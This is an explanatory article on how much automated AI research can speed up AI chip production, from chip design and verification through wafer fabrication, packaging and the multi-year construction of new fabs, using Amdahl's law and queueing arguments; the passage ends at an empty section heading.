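# Which Steps of Chip Production Automated AI Research Cannot Speed Up

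## How is an AI chip made, and what would it mean to speed that up?

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions that make up an AI model. Companies such as Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design these chips, and a small number of factories make them, mainly those of the Taiwanese company TSMC. Developers need the chips to train a model and again every time someone uses it. The total calculating capacity available for both is usually called compute.

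AI systems also do a growing share of AI research, including writing code, running experiments and analysing results. Here, automated research means the mental work of research and engineering that AI systems do without handling materials. If it could speed up chip production as much as it speeds up programming, better AI would lead to more compute, which would in turn lead to better AI. But chip production also involves chemistry, construction and paperwork, so faster engineering shortens only part of the work, and the size of that part depends on the step.

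### From a design to a working chip

Production begins with design. Engineers use a specialised programming language to describe what the chip should do. They check the description by simulation, then convert it into a layout, the exact geometry of every layer of transistors and wiring. A current AI processor has tens or hundreds of billions of transistors, and designing a new one takes a team about two to three years. Companies overlap work on several designs, which is how Nvidia can release a new generation roughly every year.

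Once the layout is final, a specialised workshop makes the masks, which are plates that each carry the pattern of one layer of the chip. An advanced chip needs several dozen masks, and making a set takes weeks.

Next, a factory (a "fab") processes the wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across, building many chips on it at once, layer by layer. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film, coat it with light-sensitive material, project the mask's pattern onto it, etch away whatever the pattern leaves unprotected, and then clean, polish and measure the surface. The finest layers need an EUV scanner, which prints with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these scanners for commercial use. A leading-edge wafer goes through more than a thousand operations. Its cycle time, the time it takes to pass through the whole fab, is three to four months, much of which it spends waiting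 for the next machine.

Test equipment then checks each chip electrically, and saws cut the wafer into separate chips, or dies. The share of dies that work is the yield. The working dies go on to advanced packaging, which joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that other fabs have made in the meantime. TSMC calls its main version of this process CoWoS.

Companies do not publish exact times for these later stages, so outsiders infer them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that fabs make the processor dies (logic dies) about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging takes place about 8 weeks before. Its methodology for a related data set gives 10 weeks for logic dies, with a range of 8 to 14, counted from when the wafer leaves the fab. That roughly matches one to four weeks of testing and cutting, followed by about eight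 weeks of packaging, assembly and final tests. The 16-week figure is also consistent with these times if it counts from the middle of the wafer's stay in the fab. Neither figure should be treated as accurate to within a few weeks.

In the last stage, installation, technicians mount the chips on boards, the boards in servers and the servers in racks, and connect power, cooling and networks. This takes weeks if the data centre is ready, but it can take years if the building or the grid connection is missing.

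A finished layout can become a saleable chip in roughly six to nine months if nothing goes wrong. Usually, though, engineers find errors in the first samples, correct the layout, order new masks for the affected layers and send another batch of wafers through the fab, which adds months each time.

Much slower work has to be finished before anyone sends a layout to the fab, so the six to nine months don't include it. A large fab costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to plan, build and equip. Its machines come from a handful of suppliers, who can build only a limited number each year. Every new material, machine or process also has to pass qualification, the tests required before it can be used on products.

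### Delay and rate

The first unit takes six to nine months, but we can infer little from that delay about the rate of output afterwards, because a fab works on many wafers at once. Epoch AI estimates from TSMC's revenue that the company shipped about 400,000 wafers of its 3-nanometre generation in the last quarter of 2025, or more than 4,000 a day.

By Little's law, a basic result of queueing theory, the number of items in a system equals the rate at which they leave multiplied by the time each one spends inside. If the cycle time is 100 days and 4,000 wafers leave each day, 400,000 wafers are in progress at any moment. If automated research found a better schedule that cut the cycle time to 80 days, customers would receive a new chip 20 days sooner, and TSMC would have 80,000 fewer unfinished wafers. But if the machines were already running at full capacity, the fabs would still ship 4,000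 wafers a day. Raising that rate requires more machines, faster machines or fewer operations per wafer. A higher yield also increases chip output, because each wafer carries more working chips.

A shorter delay still helps when demand grows fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an overview of its hardware data, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If the same growth had happened two months earlier, the computing power sold per quarter would be about 16% higher at any given date. This would be a one-time gain, whereas the gain from a faster growth rate would compound.

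### Better chips and more chips

"Speeding up chip production" can mean getting better chips out of the same fabs or getting more chips out of more fabs, and people often switch between the two meanings. Recent figures for Google's own AI chip, the TPU, show both. Epoch AI estimates that Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second quarter. The compute in those shipments doubled, to the equivalent of two million H100s (the H100 is a 2022 Nvidia chip used as a common unit). The increase in the number of chips accounts for a factor of about 1.65, and a shift to more powerful chips accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.2.

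What makes a chip better depends on the work it does. Epoch AI also calculates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. The agent figure includes memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic, so a designer can make a chip much more useful without increasing its arithmetic capacity by as much.

Improving chips takes different inputs from making more of them. Manufacturers can make a newly designed chip on existing machines, and the design mostly requires engineering effort, which automated research can supply. The benefit arrives with the next product generation, though the manufacturing process, memory and power supply limit its size. Building more fabs to increase output requires land, concrete and machines.

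Some cases fall between these and need neither a new design nor a new fab. A fab can raise its yield, or a manufacturer can give AI chips wafers that would have gone into phones. There were plenty of wafers to reallocate in 2025. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips took over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply that year, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. An extra logic fab would have added few AI chips, because packaging and memory were the binding constraints, the steps whose capacity sets total output at a given moment.

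### Four kinds of time

How much automated research can speed up a step depends on what takes up the time. Thinking time is time spent on design, analysis, planning or software. It includes the months engineers spend checking a processor's design by simulation before anyone makes a mask, and automated research can shorten those months.

Experiment time is the time a physical test takes to run. In a common reliability test, engineers keep chips hot and under voltage for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, to find out how many fail early. Better choices can reduce the number of tests, but each remaining test must run for its full length.

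Build time is the time spent making, moving, installing or processing physical things, or queueing for a limited number of machines. For example, a product wafer spends three to four months in the fab. Permission time is the wait for a legal permit, a customer's approval or an investment decision, such as the months an authority spends examining the environmental permit for a new fab.

A batch of test wafers passes through the same machines as a batch of products, so its months could be counted as either experiment time or build time. We count a batch's time as experiment time if the purpose is to learn something and as build time if the purpose is to sell the chips.

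### Amdahl's law

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer architect at IBM, made an argument about parallel computers that applies to any project with a fast part and a slow part. In its usual form it reads

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original duration that gets faster, s is the factor by which that share gets faster, and S is the resulting speed-up of the whole.

A 30-month project that is 40% thinking time has 12 months of thinking and 18 months of everything else. If thinking becomes twice as fast, the project takes 24 months. If it becomes ten times as fast, the project takes 19.2 months. If thinking becomes instant, the project still takes 18 months, and S is 1.67. The first doubling saves six months, and any further speedup can save at most six more.

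Even this formula can overstate the time saved, because it assumes that tasks happen one after another. When engineers plan the next phase while builders are still pouring concrete, faster planning saves time only if the builders would otherwise have had to wait for the plans.

The larger weakness is that Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of steps, so it can underestimate the speedup when research changes the list. EUV lithography made such a change. Fabs used to print their finest patterns by splitting a single layer over several exposures, each with its own mask and round of etching and cleaning. One EUV exposure can replace several of those rounds. Applying Amdahl's law to the older sequence would not have predicted this. But it took decades of experiments and machine building before fabs could use EUV.

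Research can also reduce the number of test rounds a project needs. Suppose six rounds of test wafers, at a month and a half each, take up nine of the 18 remaining months. If better-chosen tests make three rounds enough, the 18 months fall to 13.5, even though each round takes as long as before. The minimum time therefore depends partly on how well AI systems choose experiments, and there is now some evidence on that.

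### What automated research can do in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. That length doubled every four months in METR's original plot, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks for a November 2026 update and found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

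Models do less well on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. Training may be part of the reason. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts, works well where a computer can check success automatically. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or, as in much of the work on chip manufacturing, slow to confirm.

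Reports from inside AI companies are similarly mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks lasting up to a few days, while people still set the priorities. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models).

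METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the broadest estimate. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimates that AI capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the estimate. If thinking time in chip engineering were also halved, the 30-month project above would take 24 months.

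The most direct evidence on choosing experiments comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of eight open-ended problems from AI research. The model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried them out one at a time on a single H100. The models were compared with the best attempt on each problem from a group of 24 human experts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached equal scores with 2.3 times less computing time (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Because the experiments ran one after another, using less computing time meant less waiting, which is what experiment time consists of. Models are also getting better at predicting results before a test runs, and researchers can skip tests whose results are predictable.

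Some of the benchmark's other findings matter for factories. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much results vary from run to run, and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, a habit that would lead to expensive mistakes in a fab, where no two wafers come out quite alike. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature, which gives little support to hopes that models will soon invent ways to avoid a production step, though the human submissions contained none either.

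METR's tasks and TasteVal both consist of computer work that gives quick results. Scoring a TasteVal submission typically takes under ten minutes, and a run with all its rounds of experiments ends within 120 hours. By contrast, a single round of experiments takes about three months when a batch of test wafers has to go through the full manufacturing process.

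## Which steps are mostly thinking, and how much faster have they become?

Automated research can save the most time in design, because almost all the work before tape-out, when the fab receives the finished layout, happens on a computer. For a leading-edge chip, reaching tape-out takes 18 to 36 months, a team of hundreds and over $400 million, according to *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026). All three work at Verkor, which builds AI agents for chip design.

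The work starts with architecture, which means choosing which blocks a chip needs and how to connect them. Engineers then write register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which specifies what the circuit computes and stores on every clock cycle. After verification and layout, computational lithography calculates the mask shapes that will print the layout correctly.

Verification takes the most time, about half of project time in Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people who work on chip projects. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023) estimated that coding and verification together take 60 to 80% of design time and resources, which leaves 20 to 40% for architecture and layout. Teams overlap these phases, so the shares don't convert directly into months.

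### Architecture and circuit code

An agent can now take a small design from a written request to a layout in hours. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave an agent a simulator to check its work against and a 219-word description of a simple processor. In 12 hours, without further help, it wrote the code, tested it and produced a layout with a clock rate of 1.48 GHz. They estimate that the processor would perform about as well as a budget Intel chip from 2011. Nobody manufactured it, because the layout used a research model of a 7-nanometre process. It is also only 70 micrometres on a side, while a large AI processor covers more than 100,000 times that area.

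Some people in the industry objected that the underlying models had probably seen similar processors in their training data. The follow-up test partly answered this by having Verkor's agent build hardware for TurboQuant, a compression method that Google had announced weeks earlier and for which the team knew of no existing circuit. In about 80 hours the agent produced a working design with 5,129 arithmetic units and mapped it to an FPGA, a chip whose logic the user configures after manufacture. On a 16-nanometre TSMC process the block would cover 5.7 mm², under 1% of the area of a large AI processor. The instructions allowed the agent to leave out all error handling, which a commercial chip would need. Krishna and colleagues now name human review as the main bottleneck.

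Google's AlphaEvolve agent repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the agent proposed a circuit so efficient that engineers built it into the next generation of its TPU chips. The agent also found better rules for which data a chip's fast memory should discard first, in two days instead of months. Both results are reported by the company, and each concerns a single component.

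The best-known example of AI-assisted design of a whole AI chip is Jalapeño, which OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled in June 2026. OpenAI reports that the chip reached tape-out in nine months, with help from its own models. The announcement also describes the nine months as "from design to production", but manufacturing alone takes about six, so the figure probably refers to tape-out. It's hard to tell how much of the speed came from AI. *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (2026) found that agents do well when they write in a higher-level language that a tool translates into RTL. It cited Jalapeño as a sign that industry is adopting this method, but noted that OpenAI had released no details of its design flow.

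Long before language models could write circuit code, Google designed, verified, built and deployed its first TPU in 15 months, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017). Subtracting about six months for manufacturing leaves about nine for design. The TPU was much simpler than Jalapeño, so AI may well have saved OpenAI a lot of time, but a focused team building a specialized chip could already work quickly without it.

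### Verification

Verification engineers run a simulated chip through as many situations as they can and compare its behaviour with a trusted reference. Unlike a software bug, which a company can patch after release, a bug in silicon can require new masks and another trip through the fab. Krishna and colleagues estimate that a set of masks for a 2-nanometre chip costs over $30 million.

*AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably agents write correct circuits. Four coding agents, running on Anthropic and OpenAI models, had to write RTL for hardware that runs a small language model and matches a reference program to the last bit. The agents debugged their designs against public tests, and the frozen designs were then graded on hidden tests. Depending on the agent, 48 to 61% of attempts passed, and the agents spent 24 to 31 agent-hours per accepted design. For the four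 small language models where agents tried both starting points, they succeeded in 408 of 704 attempts when they adapted a working design, and in 239 of 704 when they started from little more than a list of interfaces. The result for adapted designs is closer to the situation of chip companies, which also usually start from an existing design.

Wang and colleagues then ran 69 of the accepted designs on new inputs and under new conditions. The designs gave exact results in 2,123 of 2,208 runs (96%), but 45 of the 69 failed at least once. Few failures came from new inputs alone. Most appeared when the memory was slow to respond, when the circuit restarted in the middle of its work, or when it started with data already in its cache. Any one of these faults could ruin a commercial chip, so a 96% success rate is weak evidence that a design is ready to manufacture.

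The agents needed 13.4 agent-hours per accepted design when the tests reported only a wrong output. Reporting the first stored value that went wrong cut this to 6.5 agent-hours.

Some of the remaining time is computer time, which faster reasoning doesn't shorten. One full check of a mid-sized design in the benchmark takes 162 minutes, so a 12-hour attempt allows at most four. Verkor's agent had too few simulation servers and could test its TurboQuant design only on very short texts. More servers help when engineers can split up the tests, but a single long test has to run in sequence. Hardware emulators typically run a large design at around one megahertz, and at that speed, emulating one second of a 1.7 GHz chip's operation takes almost half an hour.

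AI tools have not yet made first samples more reliable across the industry. In Siemens EDA's survey, summarized in *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), 5% of chip projects reported that their first silicon was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* gives a historical rate of around 30%, but Siemens EDA changed how it recruits participants in 2024, so the older figures are not strictly comparable. Siemens EDA does not blame any single cause, and points out that chips now contain more processors and more software that must work together.

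Few AI-assisted designs have reached a fab. *From Prompts to Silicon* (2026) describes eleven from a design competition in which students used language models to write the code. All eleven passed the final physical checks and were sent for fabrication, but mentors and professional engineers had finalised nine of them. According to the paper, no language model designed a correct chip on its own.

### Layout and the AlphaChip dispute

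Layout begins with floorplanning, in which engineers position a chip's large blocks, mostly memories, so that the much smaller logic cells and the wiring fit around them. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a reinforcement-learning system, later named AlphaChip, produced floorplans as good as or better than those of human experts in under six hours. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, the same work takes people weeks or months, and Google has used the system in three generations of TPU. The Decoder reports that AlphaChip placed 10 blocks of one TPU, with wires 3.2% shorter than in the engineers' version, and 25 blocks of a later one.

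Outside researchers could not reproduce the advantage. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) compared the method with simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that tries random changes and accepts bad ones less and less often. Annealing generally did better with far less computing. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the critics had skipped pre-training, in which the system practises on earlier chips, had used a twentieth as many machines to gather experience, and had stopped training too early.

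Cheng and colleagues then repeated the comparison with Google's released pre-trained model, ten times as many experience-gathering jobs and twice the suggested training. AlphaChip met timing targets better in six of nine cases, but annealing produced shorter wiring in seven. On the larger designs, human experts did better in five of six comparisons. For one design, AlphaChip used about 21,500 CPU-hours, annealing used about 900 and a commercial tool used fewer than three. As of November 2025, Google had still not released all of its data and code. Patrick Madden, one of the critics, told Communications of the ACM that Google could settle the matter by running the public benchmarks itself.

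Google's results on its own chips may be real, since its system was trained on TPU blocks that outsiders cannot see. But the human experts in the retest needed under 12 hours per design, so on designs like those even instant floorplanning would cut only hours from the schedule, whichever side of the dispute is right.

General-purpose agents are still well behind engineers at floorplanning. *Evaluating AI Agents for Industrial-Level Chip Floorplanning* (Nova-Silicon Team, 2026) tested agents on a real industrial design in which 99 large blocks fill 71% of an L-shaped area. After standard tools placed the remaining logic, the team scored each floorplan out of 100 on congestion, timing and other properties. An engineer's earlier floorplan scored 91.88. The team's own specialised system averaged 57.97 and reached 81.09 at best, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the strongest general model, averaged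 31.17 and reached 64.75. The test covers a single design, and the team both wrote the scoring rule and entered its own system, so that system's lead over GPT-6 Astra is weak evidence. The engineer's lead is more credible because the team had no interest in showing it.

### Mask calculation

The finest features on a chip are close to the smallest that a scanner's optics can resolve, so the light blurs and neighbouring shapes distort each other. Software compensates by distorting the mask in advance. For each patch, it simulates the printed result, compares it with the intended shape, adjusts the mask and repeats. It does this for billions of shapes on dozens of masks.

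Graphics processors suit this work because they can calculate many patches at once. In 2023 Nvidia introduced cuLitho, a software library for these calculations. It said the library could make them up to 40 times faster and that a mask that had taken two weeks to calculate could be ready overnight. TSMC began moving the library into production the following year. The figures come from Nvidia, which sells the processors, and most of the gain comes from parallel hardware, with little from AI doing engineers' work. At best the speed-up takes a few weeks off the schedule. Engineers still have to spend time on experiments to calibrate the simulation against printed test wafers.

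### What a better design gains on the same fabs

A better design can deliver more useful computing from the same number of wafers. The simplest way is to use numbers with fewer bits. The area of a multiplier circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so halving the bits makes room for about four times as many multipliers. The Jalapeño chip's peak speed rises by about that much, from 3.4 quadrillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers to 13.4 quadrillion on 4-bit numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

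The gain from using fewer bits per number will run out soon. The industry has gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and 4, so only two halvings are left to reach a single bit. Models also lose accuracy as their numbers get coarser, and a 2-bit number can take only four values, compared with 16 for a 4-bit number. Tom's Hardware already doubts that Jalapeño's 4-bit format is precise enough for training.

Memory speed, rather than arithmetic, often limits how fast a chip can run a model. To produce one token (a word or part of a word), a model has to read all the weights it uses from memory. Suppose it uses 200 billion weights of 8 bits each, or 200 gigabytes. Jalapeño reads its memory at up to 15.4 terabytes per second, so it can read the weights at most 77 times a second, and each user gets at most 77 tokens per second however many multipliers the chip has. Storing the weights in 4 bits doubles this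 limit to 154. Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *AI+HW 2035*, call data movement the dominant bottleneck for large models and write that it now uses more energy than computing.

OpenAI designed Jalapeño around this limit. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra can do about three times as much 8-bit arithmetic as Jalapeño, but Jalapeño reads memory almost twice as fast per chip. Some of that advantage comes from a newer generation of HBM, and HBM was already a binding constraint in 2025. Designers can also reduce the memory a model needs, as Verkor's TurboQuant circuit does by shrinking the model's working memory 4.3-fold.

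Faster links between chips help when a model is spread over many of them. Jalapeño chips exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second within a group of 128 and at 200 across a group of 2,048. Better links and faster memory both reduce the time a chip spends waiting for data. By Amdahl's law, a chip that waits 60% of the time can become at most 2.5 times as productive this way. Further gains require more arithmetic capacity, which on the same manufacturing process means using more silicon or fewer bits per number.

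AI agents have found smaller gains of this kind themselves. In a second part of *AIChipBench*, they had to make a correct design at least 5% faster with at most 2% more logic. They succeeded in 569 of 1,536 attempts, with median gains of 12 to 17% depending on the agent. The benchmark's own optimised versions gained about 12%. In more than a third of the attempts, the agent failed to deliver a correct design.

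A shorter design phase also lets designers start later, when it is easier to guess what models will look like by the time the chip arrives. They have to guess because, as Chen and colleagues point out, AI methods change within months and hardware takes years.

### From finished file to installed chip

Even if an AI system could produce a flawless layout instantly, the chip would still take about six months to reach users. At the short end, it takes three weeks to make the masks, 13 to process the wafers, eight to test, package and assemble the chips, and two to install them in a data centre that is ready, for a total of 26 weeks. The mask and installation times are assumed round numbers. A fab can process a small priority batch faster by letting it skip the queues. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip fits the six-month estimate. Samples were running AI workloads in the lab when OpenAI announced it, according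 to Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Broadcom unveil first AI inference chip*, and OpenAI planned large-scale deployment for about half a year later.

But most first samples have faults. Engineers wait about 18 weeks before they can find one: three for masks, 13 for wafers and two for sample tests. Even if they correct the layout instantly, the second pass takes another 26 weeks, for a total of 44 weeks, or about ten months. Fabs can shorten the second pass by holding back some wafers before the wiring layers go on. If changing the wiring is enough to fix the fault, the second pass needs only a few new masks and perhaps half the processing, and the total falls to about eight and a half months.

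A project with a 24-month design phase and one full second pass takes about 34 months. Doubling the speed of design would cut that to 22 months, and instant design would still leave ten. Verification also saves time that these figures leave out, because each faulty pass it prevents avoids about four months of waiting, so an agent that finishes a design three months early but lets through one more serious fault makes the project slower.

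| Kind of time | What it covers in a chip project | Rough duration |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking time | Architecture, code, verification, layout and mask calculation, including hours of simulation that only more computers can shorten | 18 to 36 months |
| Experiment time | Masks, wafers and sample tests for a pass that turns out to be faulty | 18 weeks per faulty pass |
| Build time | Masks, wafers, packaging and installation for the chips that customers use | 26 weeks |
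| Permission time | The decisions to pay for masks and reserve fab capacity | Usually overlaps with design |

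## Why does it take years to build a fab?

Once existing fabs are full, a finished layout can't be manufactured until someone builds another fab. According to SemiWiki, TSMC chairman C.C. Wei estimates that construction takes two to three years, and that bringing the fab up to full output takes one to two more. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that a new generation takes five to seven years, from developing the technology to high-volume production. TSMC benefits if potential rivals believe these estimates, and Wei gave the first in a discussion of Elon Musk's planned fab. Still, figures from the companies that build fabs are close to his.

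### From bare ground to the first wafers

The company first needs a site that meets the requirements listed in *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The land has to be free of earthquakes and far from highways and railways, because vibration disturbs the machines. A modern fab uses about five million gallons of water a day, and a leading-edge one can use as much electricity as 50,000 homes.

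Permits can also delay construction. In the United States, a fab needs an air-pollution permit under the Clean Air Act before construction starts. Getting one took 12 to 18 months for some large projects, according to a 2017 White House report that VerWey cites. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later set itself a goal of six months. Federal subsidies can also trigger a review under the National Environmental Policy Act, and the 1,276 full impact statements filed between 2010 and 2018 took 4.5 years on average. Congress has since exempted some fabs from that review, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*.

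Meanwhile, engineers design a building in which most of the space serves a single floor, the cleanroom, where fans and filters keep dust off the wafers. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* describes one level of fans above the cleanroom and two levels below it for pumps, transformers, chillers and the main pipes. For one such factory, builders dig out more than a million cubic metres of soil and rock, pour 600,000 cubic metres of concrete and lay 9,000 kilometres of cable.

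Some of this work has to happen in a fixed order. Concrete must harden before it can carry steel, and a cleanroom needs a closed building around it. Before the production machines can arrive, fans have to push in enough filtered air to keep the pressure higher inside than outside, which keeps dust out. Builders call this milestone "blow down", and Featherstone, a construction executive, uses it to mark the end of the first building phase. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet* reports that the machines move in only after technicians have checked that temperature, pressure and humidity are stable.

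Exyte, a German company that has helped build nearly 300 fabs, says a large fab may hold 2,000 tools, each with about 50 connections for electricity, gases, chemicals, water and exhaust. That makes about 100,000 connections, or 270 a day if crews finish them in a year. A fab can start selling chips before crews have installed every tool, but it cannot finish a wafer until at least one tool of every necessary kind works.

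Builders save time by overlapping the other steps. In Exyte's figures for the United States, permits and design take 14 to 20 months, but construction starts in month 14, so up to six months of design work overlaps with construction. Austin Commercial (2026), a construction company, advises ordering cleanroom systems, gas and chemical equipment, and electrical gear early because they take a long time to arrive. Tools also need to be ordered early, especially lithography machines, which have long delivery times.

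### How long it takes, by two different clocks

VerWey's brief contains the largest public comparison of fab construction times. It covers about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020, using the World Fab Forecast, a commercial database from the industry association SEMI. These fabs took an average of 682 days, or about 22 months, to go from the start of construction to the start of production.

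Exyte's figures come from a talk by its executive Herbert Blaschitz, and they start the clock earlier, when work on permits and design begins.

| Region | CSET: construction start to production, average 1990–2020 | Exyte: permits and design to completion | Construction only, in Exyte's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 days | not given | not given |
| South Korea | 620 days | not given | not given |
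| Taiwan | 654 days | 19 months | 13 months |
| Europe (CSET includes the Middle East) | 690 days | 34 months | 24 months |
| China | 701 days | not given | not given |
| Americas (Exyte: United States) | 736 days | 38 months | 24 months |
| Southeast Asia (Exyte: Singapore and Malaysia) | 781 days | 23 months | 16 months |

Accounts differ on when Exyte's construction time ends. Semiconductor Digest, which reported on the talk, says it ends when the fab can start making wafers. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* says it ends at handover, when the builder passes the facility to its owner. The handover definition fits CSET's data better. Taiwanese fabs built in the 2010s took 642 days, or 21 months, from construction start to production, eight months longer than Exyte's construction time. American fabs built in that decade took 918 days, or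 30 months, six months longer than Exyte's. Installing tools and making the first wafers would account for gaps of about that size.

CSET's 682-day count may also end before the fab sells many chips. OECD's *The chip landscape*, which draws on another SEMI database, counts a fab as producing from its first pilot run. If the dates VerWey used follow the same rule, the count ends when the fab is still making test wafers. The OECD also warns that commercial fab data contain many educated guesses.

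Southeast Asia is the slowest region in CSET's data but the second fastest in Exyte's. CSET's figure is an average over three decades for the whole region, while Exyte's is a typical time for two countries, so both could be right. Taiwan's lead is also less certain than Exyte's table suggests. Among fabs that can start at least 100,000 wafers a month, Taiwan's were the slowest of the five Asian regions in VerWey's comparison, at 731 days, although Taiwan had only a handful of fabs that large. VerWey also left out expansions of existing sites, a common way for TSMC to add capacity.

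### Why a fab takes longer in Arizona than in Taiwan

Concrete hardens at the same rate in Phoenix as in Tainan, and an etching machine needs the same pipes in both places. Comparing construction times in the United States and Taiwan is therefore a natural experiment that holds physics fixed. The comparison is imperfect because companies choose where to build and don't build identical fabs everywhere.

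By Exyte's figures, a fab takes 19 months longer to build in the United States than in Taiwan. Eight of those months come before construction, because permits and design take 14 months in the United States and six in Taiwan. The other 11 come from construction.

Working hours explain part of those 11 months, since Taiwanese crews build around the clock and American crews usually don't. Exyte estimates that a large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work. If each person works 2,000 hours a year, 35 million hours would take about 8,750 people 24 months, or about 16,000 people 13 months. That many people can share a site much more easily if they work in shifts. Intel reports 6,000 construction workers for one of its fabs, and they would need almost three years to work 35 million hours at the same rate.

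Blaschitz names experience as one of the main reasons Taiwan builds fabs quickly. Taiwanese drawings leave out about half of what Western ones contain because the crews already know how to do the work. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* reports that the United States is short of builders who have worked on a fab, and that fab projects there compete with other construction for electricians.

The American trend also suggests lost practice. The average American fab took 665 days to build in the 1990s and 918 days in the 2010s, 38% longer, while the number of new fabs fell from 55 to 22 per decade. Fabs became more complicated everywhere over that period, but Taiwan's average rose by only 5%, from 610 to 642 days. VerWey blames permitting for part of the American slowness. Permits may well delay the start of construction, but they can explain little of this trend, because VerWey starts counting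 only after the builder has the permits needed to break ground.

Permit rules can also slow work at an existing fab, since changing its equipment can require a new permit. In Oregon, Intel obtained a flexible air permit that approved such changes in advance as long as total emissions stayed under a limit. Intel made 150 to 200 changes under it and saved hundreds of business days because regulators had changed the rule, not because any analysis was faster.

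### How much could better planning save?

Automated research could do much of the design and planning behind a fab. The best-known proposal for using software this way is Exyte's "virtual commissioning". Commissioning normally means starting up the finished building's air, water, power and gas systems to find out what doesn't work. Exyte builds a digital model of the plant during the design phase and runs the model first, so engineers can find an undersized pump or a scheduling clash while it is still cheap to fix.

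Exyte, which sells the method as a service, credits it with energy savings worth millions of dollars a year at a very large German fab and says it pays for itself in under six months. Exyte gives no figure for time saved. The real systems still have to start up and hold steady before tools can move in, so the model can prevent failed tests but can't replace the final test.

McKinsey reports that another planning tool, a shared digital platform called a "control tower" that tracked progress and risks, helped cut one fab project's schedule by eight weeks. McKinsey advises on such projects and chose this example, so the saving may be larger than average.

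Building a fab in the United States and bringing it into production takes roughly 50 months. Permits and design take 14 months before construction starts, and construction takes 24. According to Chosun Biz, Wei says it usually takes about another year to get from moving in the tools to production. The estimate is realistic, since TSMC took about four and a half years to get from announcing its first Arizona fab to volume production.

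If design became instant, the time saved would depend on the permits. Construction could start only two months earlier if the air permit took 12 months, or eight months earlier if the EPA met its six-month goal and nothing else caused a delay. Saving McKinsey's eight weeks as well would shorten the project from 50 months to 46 with the slow permit or 40 with the fast one. Even the shorter schedule would make the project only 1.25 times as fast.

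Better planning might also make up for some of the experience American crews lack, for instance by giving each electrician exact instructions for the next connection. Nobody has measured how much time that would save. If better planning closed the entire gap with Taiwan, including the part due to permits and night shifts, an American fab would still take 31 months: six before construction, 13 for construction and 12 for tools and first wafers. Eliminating the six months before construction as well would leave 25.

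Construction can take less than those 25 months. In Japan, construction and the start of production together took an average of 584 days, or 19 months, although CSET's sample includes many fabs smaller and simpler than today's. More crews, more factory-made modules and perhaps one day robots could shorten the work further. Software alone would help less, because suppliers can cause delays. McKinsey reports that mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems arrived late on too many projects, even when builders had ordered them well in advance and suppliers had confirmed the orders.

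### Did recent projects keep their dates?

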